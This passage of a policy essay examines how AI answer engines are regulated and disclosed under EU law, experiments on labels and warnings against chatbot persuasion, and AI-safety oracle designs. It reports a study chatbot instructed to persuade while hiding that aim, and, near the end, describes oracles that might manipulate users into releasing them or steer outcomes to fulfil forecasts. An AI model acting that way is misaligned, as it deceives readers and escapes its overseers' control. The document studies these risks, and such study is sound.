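On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category that the Digital Services Act regulates most strictly. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The legal difficulty was that ChatGPT composes answers instead of returning a list of links.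 Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that the service's function is what matters, and the act's definition supports this because it covers services that return results "in any format".

| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover chat-based answer engines? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Terms of service that state the main parameters of recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance | Not clearly, because it addresses online platforms |
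| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | A public description of the main ranking parameters, their relative importance and the effect of any payment | Yes, if they count as search engines |
| EU consumer law on product searches | Information on the main ranking parameters, and clear disclosure of adverts and payments for a higher place | The payment rule does, but search engines are exempt from the parameters rule |
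| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty | The central criteria for selecting and presenting content, their weighting and an explanation of the algorithms in plain language | Doubtful if they merge sources into one text |
| UK competition authority's draft requirement for Google | Ranking that is fair and transparent to businesses, with a process for complaints | AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant |

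ChatGPT's designation does not clearly bring it under Article 27, the act's best-known rule on ranking transparency. Article 27 applies to online platforms, which store and spread material for their users, and the act treats search engines as a separate category. Article 38, which requires an option without profiling, applies to very large search engines "in addition to" the requirements of Article 27. A lawyer could argue from this wording that Article 27 also covers those search engines, but the argument is open to challenge.

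The designation does bring other duties, which OpenAI must meet by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. One is to keep a public archive of advertisements, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. For each advertisement, the archive must show who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups.

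Article 5 of the 2019 platform-to-business regulation fits answer engines better. It applies to search engines of any size, and its definition of a search engine covers results in any format. But its purpose is to protect businesses that depend on being found, so a search engine can comply by publishing a description that helps website owners understand how their pages rank. It does not have to explain how a model chooses what to emphasize.

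The EU has not repealed Article 5, although the Commission proposed doing so in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The member states' governments resisted, and in April 2026 Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed keeping the articles on ranking and on differentiated treatment, which covers favouring a company's own products, in force indefinitely. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Article 5 off its list of deletions, and Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, adds a review of the surviving articles every three years. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. According to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*,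 this position would repeal only parts of the regulation, and negotiations on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own.

Repealing the P2B Regulation could have affected the Digital Markets Act as well as disclosure. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, takes its definition of a search engine from the regulation. The Commission's proposal would have kept that definition only until the end of 2032. Göhsl sees the need to reopen the Act as a chance to adapt it to AI.

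Authorities have rarely enforced the regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes it as dormant for most of its six years, until November 2025, when Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms. It also reports that Booking changed its terms in January 2026 under pressure from France. Still, a paper published on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, opposes the repeal, partly because national authorities use Article 5 to handle businesses' complaints about ranking.

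EU consumer law deals most directly with paid rankings. Since 2022 it has required companies to clearly disclose advertisements and payments for higher product rankings in search results. The rule would cover an engine paid by a dairy to recommend its cheese. It is less clear that it would cover an engine paid by a trade association to put the case for raw milk sales first, because a policy argument isn't a product.

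Of these rules, only the German treaty explicitly aims to protect diversity of opinion. It also requires companies to make changes to their criteria visible without delay. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's powers over ranking depend on its designation of Google in October 2025, so its draft requirement of January 2026 covered Google's AI search features but could not cover ChatGPT.

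### What Google discloses

In November 2026, Google published its fullest account of how it sources AI answers, "Attribution and factuality in Search generative AI features". Search Engine Roundtable reproduces most of it. For AI Overviews, Google's system checks that the ranked results are relevant and passes snippets from those pages to the model, which writes an answer based on them and links to pages that support it. The system chooses which links to show by balancing relevance and quality signals from ordinary ranking with a clear layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources".

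Google also says its system is designed to withhold an answer that could pose a safety risk, break Google's policies or lack reliable consensus, as may happen with sensitive health topics or breaking news. Before showing an answer, the system compares it with web results, data feeds and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, to see whether they support its claims. Human evaluators check samples of answers against the pages they cite before any significant change to the models.

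Some of this is useful to know. For example, if the model works from snippets, it may never receive a caveat that appears deep in a long page. But the document gives no weights for the criteria and doesn't define a diverse set, which could mean sources from six publishers or sources representing three positions. It also doesn't specify how much disagreement counts as a lack of consensus, who decides, or how claims are ordered within an answer.

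The stated aims can also conflict. An earlier Google document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, says AI Overviews show information backed up by top web results, with links for people who want a range of perspectives. If nine of the top ten pages on raw milk sales support a ban, checking the answer against them favours the majority view. A diverse set of links beside the answer would include the minority view, but few people click those links, and readers could not tell from the published criteria that the answer had left that view out.

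A description of one component can also mislead if another changes at the same time. Search Engine Roundtable complains that Google announced a new Gemini model for Search a couple of days after starting to roll out a major ranking update. A publisher whose pages vanished from AI answers that week could not tell which change was responsible.

### Payments, partners and advertisements

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy products inside ChatGPT. It said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance, and that products available through Instant Checkout got no preference. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider price, availability, quality, whether the merchant was the main seller and whether the merchant offered Instant Checkout.

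Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each of those purchases, so a factor that OpenAI presented as a convenience for shoppers could also raise its income. OpenAI disclosed the checkout factor and the fee but not the factor's weight, so nobody outside the company could tell how often it moved a merchant up the list.

In January 2026, before it began testing ads in the United States, OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It planned to label them clearly and place them below the answer, keep conversations private from advertisers, and avoid showing ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Even with these commitments, a well-placed ad below the answer may still sway a reader.

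The effect of licensing deals on answers is harder to assess. Tobitt reports that OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism, with credit, in short summaries and extracts. IPPR asks how such relationships shape answers, and warns that smaller and local publishers could be shut out if licensed outlets appear more prominently. The Guardian was ChatGPT's most-cited outlet in IPPR's study, but it was also Gemini's, so the deal may not be the reason. If a deal is disclosed, readers know there is a motive, but not whether it affected the answer.

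IPPR's proposed "nutrition labels" would show readers, in a standard form, how a tool selects its news sources. IPPR also wants readers to have more active choice over the answers they receive. The label on an answer about raw milk might read: "Five pages from three publishers. One publisher has a paid agreement with this company. Location used: yes."

Food labels work because everyone measures fat in grams, but the sources of an answer have no agreed unit. A company could truthfully print an outlet's share of links or its share of answers, whichever looked better. A regulator would have to choose a single measure before labels could be compared. A label on each answer would also notify readers as they read, which can affect them differently than a policy page does.

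### Whether readers use the information

Most people will never see a description on a policy page. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. If two in a thousand users opened an engine's ranking policy, and reading it protected them completely, the average attitude shift would fall by about 0.2%.

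Explanations may be more useful when people are shown them directly. In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency*, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018) showed people different explanations of how Facebook ordered its News Feed. Every explanation made people more aware of how the system worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and how far they could control it. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether its output was correct. This seriously limits their use in an answer engine, because a reader who learns that "authority" is a ranking factor still can't tell whether a particular answer understates the risk of infection.

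Disclosing a payment can change behaviour if the wording is plain. In *Advertising Disclosures*, Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) changed the labels on search advertisements for a random group of users. People who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked on 25% fewer of them than people who saw "Sponsored links", and 27% fewer than people who saw "Ads". All three labels disclosed that the links were advertisements, so the difference came from the plainness of the wording. But the experiment measured clicks, and a label can only reduce clicks when there is a separate item to avoid. Readers would find it much harder to avoid the effect of a payment that had changed the emphasis of one sentence in an answer.

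No known experiment has shown readers an answer engine's ordering criteria and measured whether their attitudes shifted less. Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same slanted answer. One group would also see a general description of the criteria, another would see a specific statement such as "this system was told to put benefits first", and the third would see neither. Researchers would also need to test an answer that isn't slanted, because readers might take any disclosure as a sign of honesty and trust both answers more.

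### Why a complete list may not exist

Sabre's programmers chose their weights and could write them down, but a modern search engine learns much of its ranking from data. The importance of a factor also depends on the query and on the page's other qualities. For example, Google says in its general explanation of Search that freshness matters more for news than for dictionary definitions. Internal documentation that leaked in 2024 listed about 14,000 attributes without showing which affected ranking or by how much, so a reader would learn almost nothing about how pages are ranked from the full list.

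The model that writes the answer is even harder to describe. Its choice of opening emerges from billions of learned numbers, so no single factor corresponds to a rule like "mention benefits first". A company can publish the model's instructions and training goals, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, but these describe what the company intends, and the model may behave differently.

Publishing detailed criteria can also help people manipulate the results. Article 5 therefore exempts from disclosure algorithms and any information that would, with reasonable certainty, enable others to harm or deceive consumers by manipulating search results. Search Engine Journal soon drew tactics even from Google's general document, concluding that website owners should state the main point of each subtopic clearly, in concise passages that Google can easily lift as snippets.

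That advice may well make pages clearer, but it favours publishers who employ specialists. A raw milk company could write one crisp sentence about vitamins for the model to pick up, while a health agency leaves its evidence in a long report. The answer would then lean towards the benefits of raw milk because the company had prepared its text better.

Disclosing a factor helps manipulation more when the factor is easy to fake. An airline cannot easily shorten a flight, but a website can change the date on an old article in seconds. Google's document warns owners not to do this unless the content has substantially changed. A company could therefore safely publish more detail about a factor such as original reporting than about one such as a recent date.

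### Disclosures as claims to test

Published criteria can be valuable even if almost nobody reads them, as long as they commit the company to something an outsider can check. The Digital Services Act makes such checks possible. Companies that run very large search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The European Commission can require them to explain the design and logic of their algorithms, and approved researchers can request data to study risks such as effects on elections and public debate.

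Suppose an engine's operator says joining its checkout programme does not affect a merchant's place in product results. An auditor could test this by asking 500 shopping questions before and after a group of merchants joins. If those merchants come first in 30% of answers before and 38% after, while similar merchants that did not join rise from 30% to 31%, the programme appears to have added seven percentage points. The auditor would still have to rule out other causes, such as the joining merchants cutting their prices at the same time.

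Google's statement about consensus is also testable, at least roughly. An auditor could collect health questions on which evidence reviews agree and others on which they conflict, then record how often an AI Overview appears for each group. If it appeared equally often for both, Google would have to explain how its consensus check works. The promise of "a diverse set of helpful sources" is much harder to test, because almost any set of links might satisfy it.

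Outsiders have already used published instructions to examine a chatbot's behaviour. In May 2025, xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, after what the company called an unauthorised change had made it bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, journalists checked the published file and found a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Few of Grok's users would have read the file, but it allowed critics to question a specific instruction, which xAI removed.

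xAI later blamed the episode on other instructions, in code that fed into the bot. A published file is therefore weak evidence unless an auditor can confirm that it is complete and that the live system uses it. For an answer engine, the auditor would need the dated version of the instructions, the pages retrieved and the finished answer for a sample of real questions. With those, the auditor could run the same pages through the model with one instruction removed and see how the order and emphasis changed.

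## Labels and warnings shown beside the answer

Most readers never open a page of ranking criteria, but they see a notice beside the answer as they read. The notice is meant to change how people interpret the answer without changing the answer itself. Researchers have tested four kinds of notice, which differ in what they tell the reader and in what information the engine needs to show them.

| Notice | Possible wording for raw milk | What the engine has to know |
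|---|---|---|
| Stance label | "This page argues for raw milk" | Which side each page takes |
| Confirmation warning | "This page may reinforce your view" | Which side the page takes and what the reader already thinks |
| Authorship label | "AI-generated" | That a machine wrote the text |
| Purpose notice | "This system aims to make you favour raw milk" | What the system is trying to do |

### Labels for the side a page takes

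A stance label marks a search result as for, against or neutral on the question. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, tested labels assigned by a small language model on 203 people with strong opinions about atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Participants saw ordinary results, results with coloured stance labels, or results with both the labels and an explanation that highlighted words that had led the model to its classification. The top four results argued against the participant's opinion for half of the participants and were neutral for the other half.

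The researchers measured the variety of each person's clicks with the Shannon index, the logarithm of the Hill-Shannon score that Wright and colleagues used for claims. The index is 0 if all the clicks are on one kind of page and about 1.1 if they are split evenly among the three kinds. On results pages with neutral results at the top, it averaged 0.24 without labels, 0.55 with labels, and 0.63 with labels and explanations. The gain was smaller on the slanted results pages. Across both kinds of results page, labels increased variety significantly with or without explanations, and adding explanations made no detectable difference (p = 0.72).

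Part of this gain came from people reading fewer neutral pages. Without labels, participants tended to click the top results, which happened to be neutral on the balanced results pages. But a page could count as neutral because it gave equal numbers of arguments for each side, so someone who opened three such pages would score 0, the same as someone who opened three articles supporting their own view.

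Wu and colleagues also measured attitudes before and after the search, as an exploratory outcome. Counting movement in either direction, opinions changed by 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale in every group, and the labels made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). The slant of the ranking had no detectable effect either (p = 0.91), so there was no measured ranking effect for the labels to reduce. The experiment therefore cannot show whether stance labels protect readers from a slanted page, as the marks beside each result seemed to do in Epstein and colleagues' election experiment.

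*Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024) reports a similar experiment on the same topics with 257 people and a wider range of rankings. Labels raised the index from 0.32 to 0.43, but the difference (p = 0.026) was not significant at the 0.006 threshold the researchers had set because they were running eight tests.

Forty-nine participants, or 19%, clicked no results. When the researchers excluded them, the effect of the labels passed the threshold. This is weaker evidence than the planned test, because the labels may have affected who clicked, and dropping people on that basis undoes part of the random assignment. About 65% of the 49 had seen results strongly slanted against their opinion, compared with about half expected by chance. Cau and Tintarev suggest a backfire effect, in which people reject opposing material and end their search early, but the excess is only seven or eight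 people.

The labels also shifted clicks from neutral pages to pages that agreed with the participant, and the index counted this shift as greater diversity. Labels help open-minded readers find opposing views, but they also help committed readers find more pages they agree with. Cau and Tintarev asked participants about their attitudes again after the search but did not report the results.

Both experiments showed only pages that Wu and colleagues' model had classified correctly. In tests on new pages, the model scored 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a working engine would sometimes mislabel pages. Stance labels also suit links better than composed answers. An answer that mixes points for and against raw milk has no single side to label, and labelling the links underneath helps only the few readers who consider opening them.

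### Warnings that a page may reinforce the reader's view

A confirmation bias warning depends partly on the reader's own opinion. In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) recruited people with firm views on one of four questions, such as whether milk is healthy or whether students should wear uniforms. Each person got twelve results, six on each side. The researchers placed a warning over some of the results that agreed with the person's opinion. It warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and advised choosing another result. The covered result stayed hidden until the person clicked a button to confirm they were aware of the risk.

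In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) analysed 282 participants from that experiment and added a second experiment with 307. In the first, pages that agreed with a participant's view made up 58% of clicks on an ordinary results page and 34% when the system hid some of those pages behind warnings. The second experiment also tested showing the warning without hiding any pages.

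| Second experiment | Share of clicks on agreeing pages |
|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 53% |
| Warning on agreeing results, still visible | 41% |
| Warning on agreeing results, hidden until clicked | 34% |
| Warning on random results, hidden until clicked | 56% |

The difference between 53% and 34% was statistically significant. The paper reports no such test for the 41%, so the evidence that the warning works on its own is weaker.

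Hiding seems to have worked partly by making pages harder to reach. When the researchers hid results, 56% of participants never clicked the button to reveal one. This share was higher when the warnings were on random results (65%) than on agreeing ones (48%). Marked results received 12% of clicks when hidden and 24% when visible. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a visible warning leaves them to choose. In their 2021 paper, they also caution that results should be hidden only for the user's benefit, for instance when the user has explicitly agreed to it. An answer engine that hid half of an answer behind a warning would itself steer users by omission.

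The second experiment also tested whether attitudes changed, and found no detectable effect of the warnings (p = 0.18), though the design changed exposure considerably. The researchers had hoped for more attitude change than usual, because they wanted to loosen firm opinions. Opinions may have moved for reasons other than clicking. People whom the researchers excluded for opening no results softened their views by 1.01 points on average, compared with 0.84 among those who opened some. They may have learned something from the titles and snippets, or people who give an extreme answer once may tend to give a milder one the next time.

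An answer engine would also have to find out what the reader thinks. Rieger and colleagues asked their participants, but an engine would probably have to infer it from the reader's earlier questions. A confirmation warning would then depend on a profile of the reader's opinions, which a company could just as easily use to tell people what they want to hear.

### Labels for machine authorship

A label stating that a machine wrote the text is the easiest notice to produce, and European law now requires it of chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, explain that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people must make sure users are informed that they are dealing with an AI system. Article 50 does not prescribe how the notice should look.

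The available evidence suggests that labeling text as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasiveness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Gallegos and colleagues (2026), who found in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that written arguments were equally persuasive with and without the label. They also cite earlier work in which conversations had similar effects whether people believed they were talking to a machine or a person.

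A label naming a human author can affect readers' judgments more than one naming an AI. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans each judged the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as an appeal to tradition. The researchers told different groups that a human, an AI or some combination of the two had written the comments, or told them nothing. On a five-point scale, flawed comments averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a human label. "Human with AI assistance" had nearly the same effect as the human label (3.37). Ratings of sound comments hardly varied with the label.

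Nahar and colleagues measured judgements of logic and trust, not changes in opinion on an issue. Their experiment suggests that a human label makes people less critical, while an AI label has little effect on how critical they are. A company might therefore make readers less critical by describing its answers as written by editors with help from AI.

### Telling readers what the system is trying to do

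Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an authorship label with a notice about the system's purpose. They recruited 1,500 British adults, with quotas for sex, age and party, in the last week of July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policy proposals, chosen at random, from 0 to 100 on three questions. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and rated the proposal again.

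The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The instructions were the same for every participant, and the server that ran the chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to the notice.

About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which they had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and then a banner above and below the conversation. The rest saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it would conceal this aim. The card also included the instructions word for word. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

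| Notice | Attitude shift (points) | Suppression | Knew they were talking to an AI | Openly disagreed with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | −4% | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label with aim and instructions | 6.3 | 50% | 99% | 15.5% |

The suppression figures are calculated from the shifts. The −4% for the AI label is noise, since the groups differed by only 0.06 points after the researchers adjusted for initial attitudes. The researchers had also planned a test of whether the label's effect was too small to matter, and it ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People did notice the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it.

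The notice about the chatbot's aim reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% interval 4.4 to 9.2). It reduced the estimated shift for each of the 60 proposals, though the statistical method pulls the estimates for individual proposals towards the average. Only 79% of the participants who were shown the notice remembered it, and the researchers estimate that it reduced the shift by 8.6 points among those who noticed it.

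People who had read that the chatbot was trying to persuade them looked harder for flaws in its arguments and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Some of the reduction in persuasion could still be reluctance to admit a change of mind, since they had just read that this was the chatbot's aim.

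Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the notice disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. They also chose proposals on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and used only one model with one style of persuasion.

The main limit for answer engines is that this chatbot had a hidden goal, written down in a sentence that the researchers could quote. A similar notice could have quoted the instruction to highlight benefits or harms in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But an engine may put the benefits of raw milk first because of the pages it retrieved, the wording of the question or tendencies its model acquired in training. In those cases nobody chose the emphasis, so a notice would have no goal to disclose.

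An honest purpose notice on such an engine would have to read something like "This system has no instruction to persuade you", which could reassure people about an answer that is slanted anyway. The company could instead report the slant it has measured, for example that eight out of ten of its answers about raw milk open with the benefits. No known experiment has tested this kind of notice, and readers would still need to know whether eight out of ten is too many.

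### A general warning before the conversation

A warning about language models in general can be written without identifying a goal. In a September preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text explaining that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue".

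In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined answers to four housing questions with a choice of which of two charities would receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on topics such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. The model argued against the person's initial position, or took a random side if that position was near the middle. One group saw an additional warning that named the side the model would argue for.

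| Experiment and warning | Reduction in the shift (100-point scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First, general warning | 1.8 points | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Second, general warning | 3.2 points | 0.0 to 6.5 |
| Second, general and specific warning | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

In the second experiment, the result for the general warning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) and that the general warning alone reduced it by 46%.

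Measured in points, the combined reduction was 2.1, compared with an average change of 8.4 without a warning, which would make the reduction about a quarter rather than a half. The figures differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic and style of persuasion before averaging, which weights the cases differently. The 8.4 points are also very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3) and do not measure persuasion alone, because the model mostly argued against people's initial answers, and some of those answers would have drifted back towards the middle without any conversation. The comparison between people who did and did not see a warning is sound, but "one half" is a rough figure.

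The researchers also tested whether the warnings reduced trust in generative AI in general. Trust was 0.8 points out of 100 lower with the warnings, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.28). This is reassuring, but it does not show whether people still believed accurate answers. Every answer in these experiments was meant to persuade, so nobody saw the warning before a balanced answer or a correction of a false belief. Orchinik and Rand call for research on both kinds of answer, and note that their political questions mostly had reasonable arguments on each side.

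The missing test matters because an answer engine would show its warning beside good and bad answers alike. Suppose 19 out of 20 answers move readers 10 points closer to the evidence and one moves them 10 points away, so that readers end up 9 points closer on average. A standing warning that halved the influence of every answer would reduce that average to 4.5. Even an ideal warning that halved only the bad answer's influence would raise it to only 9.25. A general warning would do much less harm on a chatbot that always argues one side.

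### What readers did not already know

The AI label failed in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment because people already knew what it disclosed. Almost everyone who saw no notice realised they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered a label that had never been there. The notice about the chatbot's aim gave people information they could not see in the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr connect this with research on persuasion knowledge, which holds that people resist more when they recognise an attempt to influence them. They cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure adds little when the intent is already obvious.

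Even participants who saw no notice were somewhat aware of the aim to persuade them. They averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of whether they had noticed such an attempt, compared with 5.2 among those who saw the full notice. The notice may have helped by confirming a suspicion, or by raising it before the first argument rather than halfway through. Timing mattered in a similar way when Leung and Urminsky asked people to consider the opposite search. A warning beside an answer may come too late for someone who has already read the first sentence.

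Orchinik and Rand's results can fit this explanation, even though naming the model's side added almost nothing to the effect of the general warning (p = 0.86). The general warning already included the less obvious information, that a model may have motives and may select its facts. Once people are looking for a slant, they can probably tell within a message or two which side a persuasive chatbot is on. The comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points.

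Slant may be much harder to spot in a short, neutral-sounding answer about raw milk than in an openly one-sided chatbot, because the answer doesn't openly argue for a side and readers can't see which facts are missing. A specific notice such as "This answer leaves out the risk of infection" might therefore help more with the neutral-sounding answer than it did with the chatbot. But an engine that knew what its answer had left out could add the missing facts instead of a notice.

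Authorship labels may also be more useful where the source is unclear. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make this point about posts in social media feeds, which their experiment did not cover. The same could be true of a summary at the top of a search page if some readers take it for an extract from a website. Those readers would learn from the label that a model wrote the summary, but not which way it leaned.

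### Repetition and honesty

These experiments tested notices in a single session, whereas someone who uses an answer engine every day might see the same warning thousands of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect of their notice may weaken as people get used to it. Rieger and colleagues suggest repeated warnings may have a stronger effect at first and a weaker one later. Even on first sight, a fifth of the people who had to keep the full notice open for ten seconds could not recall it correctly.

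An engine could slow this habituation by showing a warning only when it has a particular reason, such as a contested question or sources that all take one side. Readers would then also learn something about the answer from the warning. But they might take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is balanced, which could make slanted answers that the engine failed to flag more persuasive.

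Another weakness of purpose notices is that they depend on the operator to tell the truth. In the experiment, the notice always matched the chatbot's instructions because the researchers supplied those instructions, taken from an earlier study, and quoted from them in the notice. A real operator would be describing itself and would have a reason to be vague. People who saw the full notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and supported stronger penalties against it (by 0.35 points) than people who saw only the AI label. A campaign would lose influence and goodwill by being honest, and could avoid both losses by falsely describing its chatbot as a guide to the issues.

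Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify political adverts and name the sponsor. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria. These disclosures show who is trying to influence the reader and how, which an authorship label leaves out. The regulation does not cover chatbots.

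A general warning doesn't depend on the operator being honest or even cooperating. A school could teach it, or a browser could display it before someone opens a chatbot. But whoever issues it knows nothing about the particular answer, so readers still have to judge for themselves whether that answer is slanted.

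## Limiting the system's motive and freedom to steer

Some AI safety researchers have proposed changing the answering system itself, rather than adding a notice beside its answers, so that it gains nothing by influencing readers or has few ways to do so. They had in mind systems far more capable than their users, where a reader would be unlikely to notice being steered.

Several of these proposals concern an "oracle", an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it from confinement, and that it will give that answer if doing so earns it the most reward.

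### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Even a reward for accuracy can give a system a motive to steer. Suppose an engine earns more reward the closer its forecast is to next month's raw milk sales. If nobody reads the forecast, sales will be either 80,000 or 120,000 litres, with equal probability. A forecast of 100,000 would be wrong by 20,000 either way. But if the engine can write a report so alarming that everyone stops buying, it can forecast zero and be exactly right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases its answer may turn it into a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way.

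Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this by never rewarding an answer that people read:

1. Someone asks about a quantity, F, that will become known later, and the system gives an answer, o.
2. A random draw that the system cannot affect decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of hiding it is small.
3. If the answer is not hidden, the system shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
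4. If the answer is hidden, nobody ever reads it. An automatic program waits until F is known, scores the answer and gives the system its reward.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 for any other. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)².

With sales measured in thousands of litres, a forecast of 100 scores −400 if it is hidden. A hidden forecast of zero scores −6,400 or −14,400, an average of −10,400, because people who haven't read the alarming report keep buying milk. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the expected rewards are −4 and −104, so the system does best by forecasting 100.

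People read a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. To show how publication can change the outcome, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the prediction was hidden. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, as though investors had reacted. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the correct hidden prediction is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error therefore fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones.

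A predictor rewarded for public accuracy could answer 10.5 instead, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. That answer would be exactly right, and it would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up that accuracy so that it has no reason to influence the outcome. For some questions, the lost accuracy doesn't matter. A health agency that asks how many people raw milk will make ill next month needs to know what would happen if nobody acted, and it hopes its response will make the forecast wrong.

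The design is easy to break. When the operators hide an answer, they must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then base its forecast on how people will react to the second one's answer. The system also learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, 100,000 questions provide 1,000 training examples and leave 1,000 people without a reply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. A more basic problem, raised in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, is that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it ignores the consequences of its answers, and ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

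### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle restricts the system's freedom instead of its motive. People draw up a list of answers they consider safe, and the system can only pick from it. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no".

Suppose the system must choose which of n listed companies' shares will do best next week. The reward could be (n − r)/(n − 1), where r is the chosen company's actual rank. With five companies, the system gets 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.5 for the third and 0 for the worst. The reward must depend only on the current question. Otherwise, the system could gain by giving a series of answers that are harmless on their own but dangerous together.

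People always see this oracle's answer, so naming a company could push up its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle replies. The answer doesn't have to be known in advance. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects to support, fund the suggested project and another chosen at random, and reward the system according to how much better its suggestion turns out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

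The length of a permitted answer can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 messages. If their question has 1,024 possible answers, they need ten bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. This is safe if they can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

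An answer engine could choose from a list of prewritten answers to common questions. A health agency might write four answers about raw milk, for healthy adults, pregnant women, parents and farmers. If all four mention E. coli, the engine cannot leave it out. But whoever writes the answers now decides their order and emphasis, and for most questions no such list exists.

### How much choice an arrangement contains

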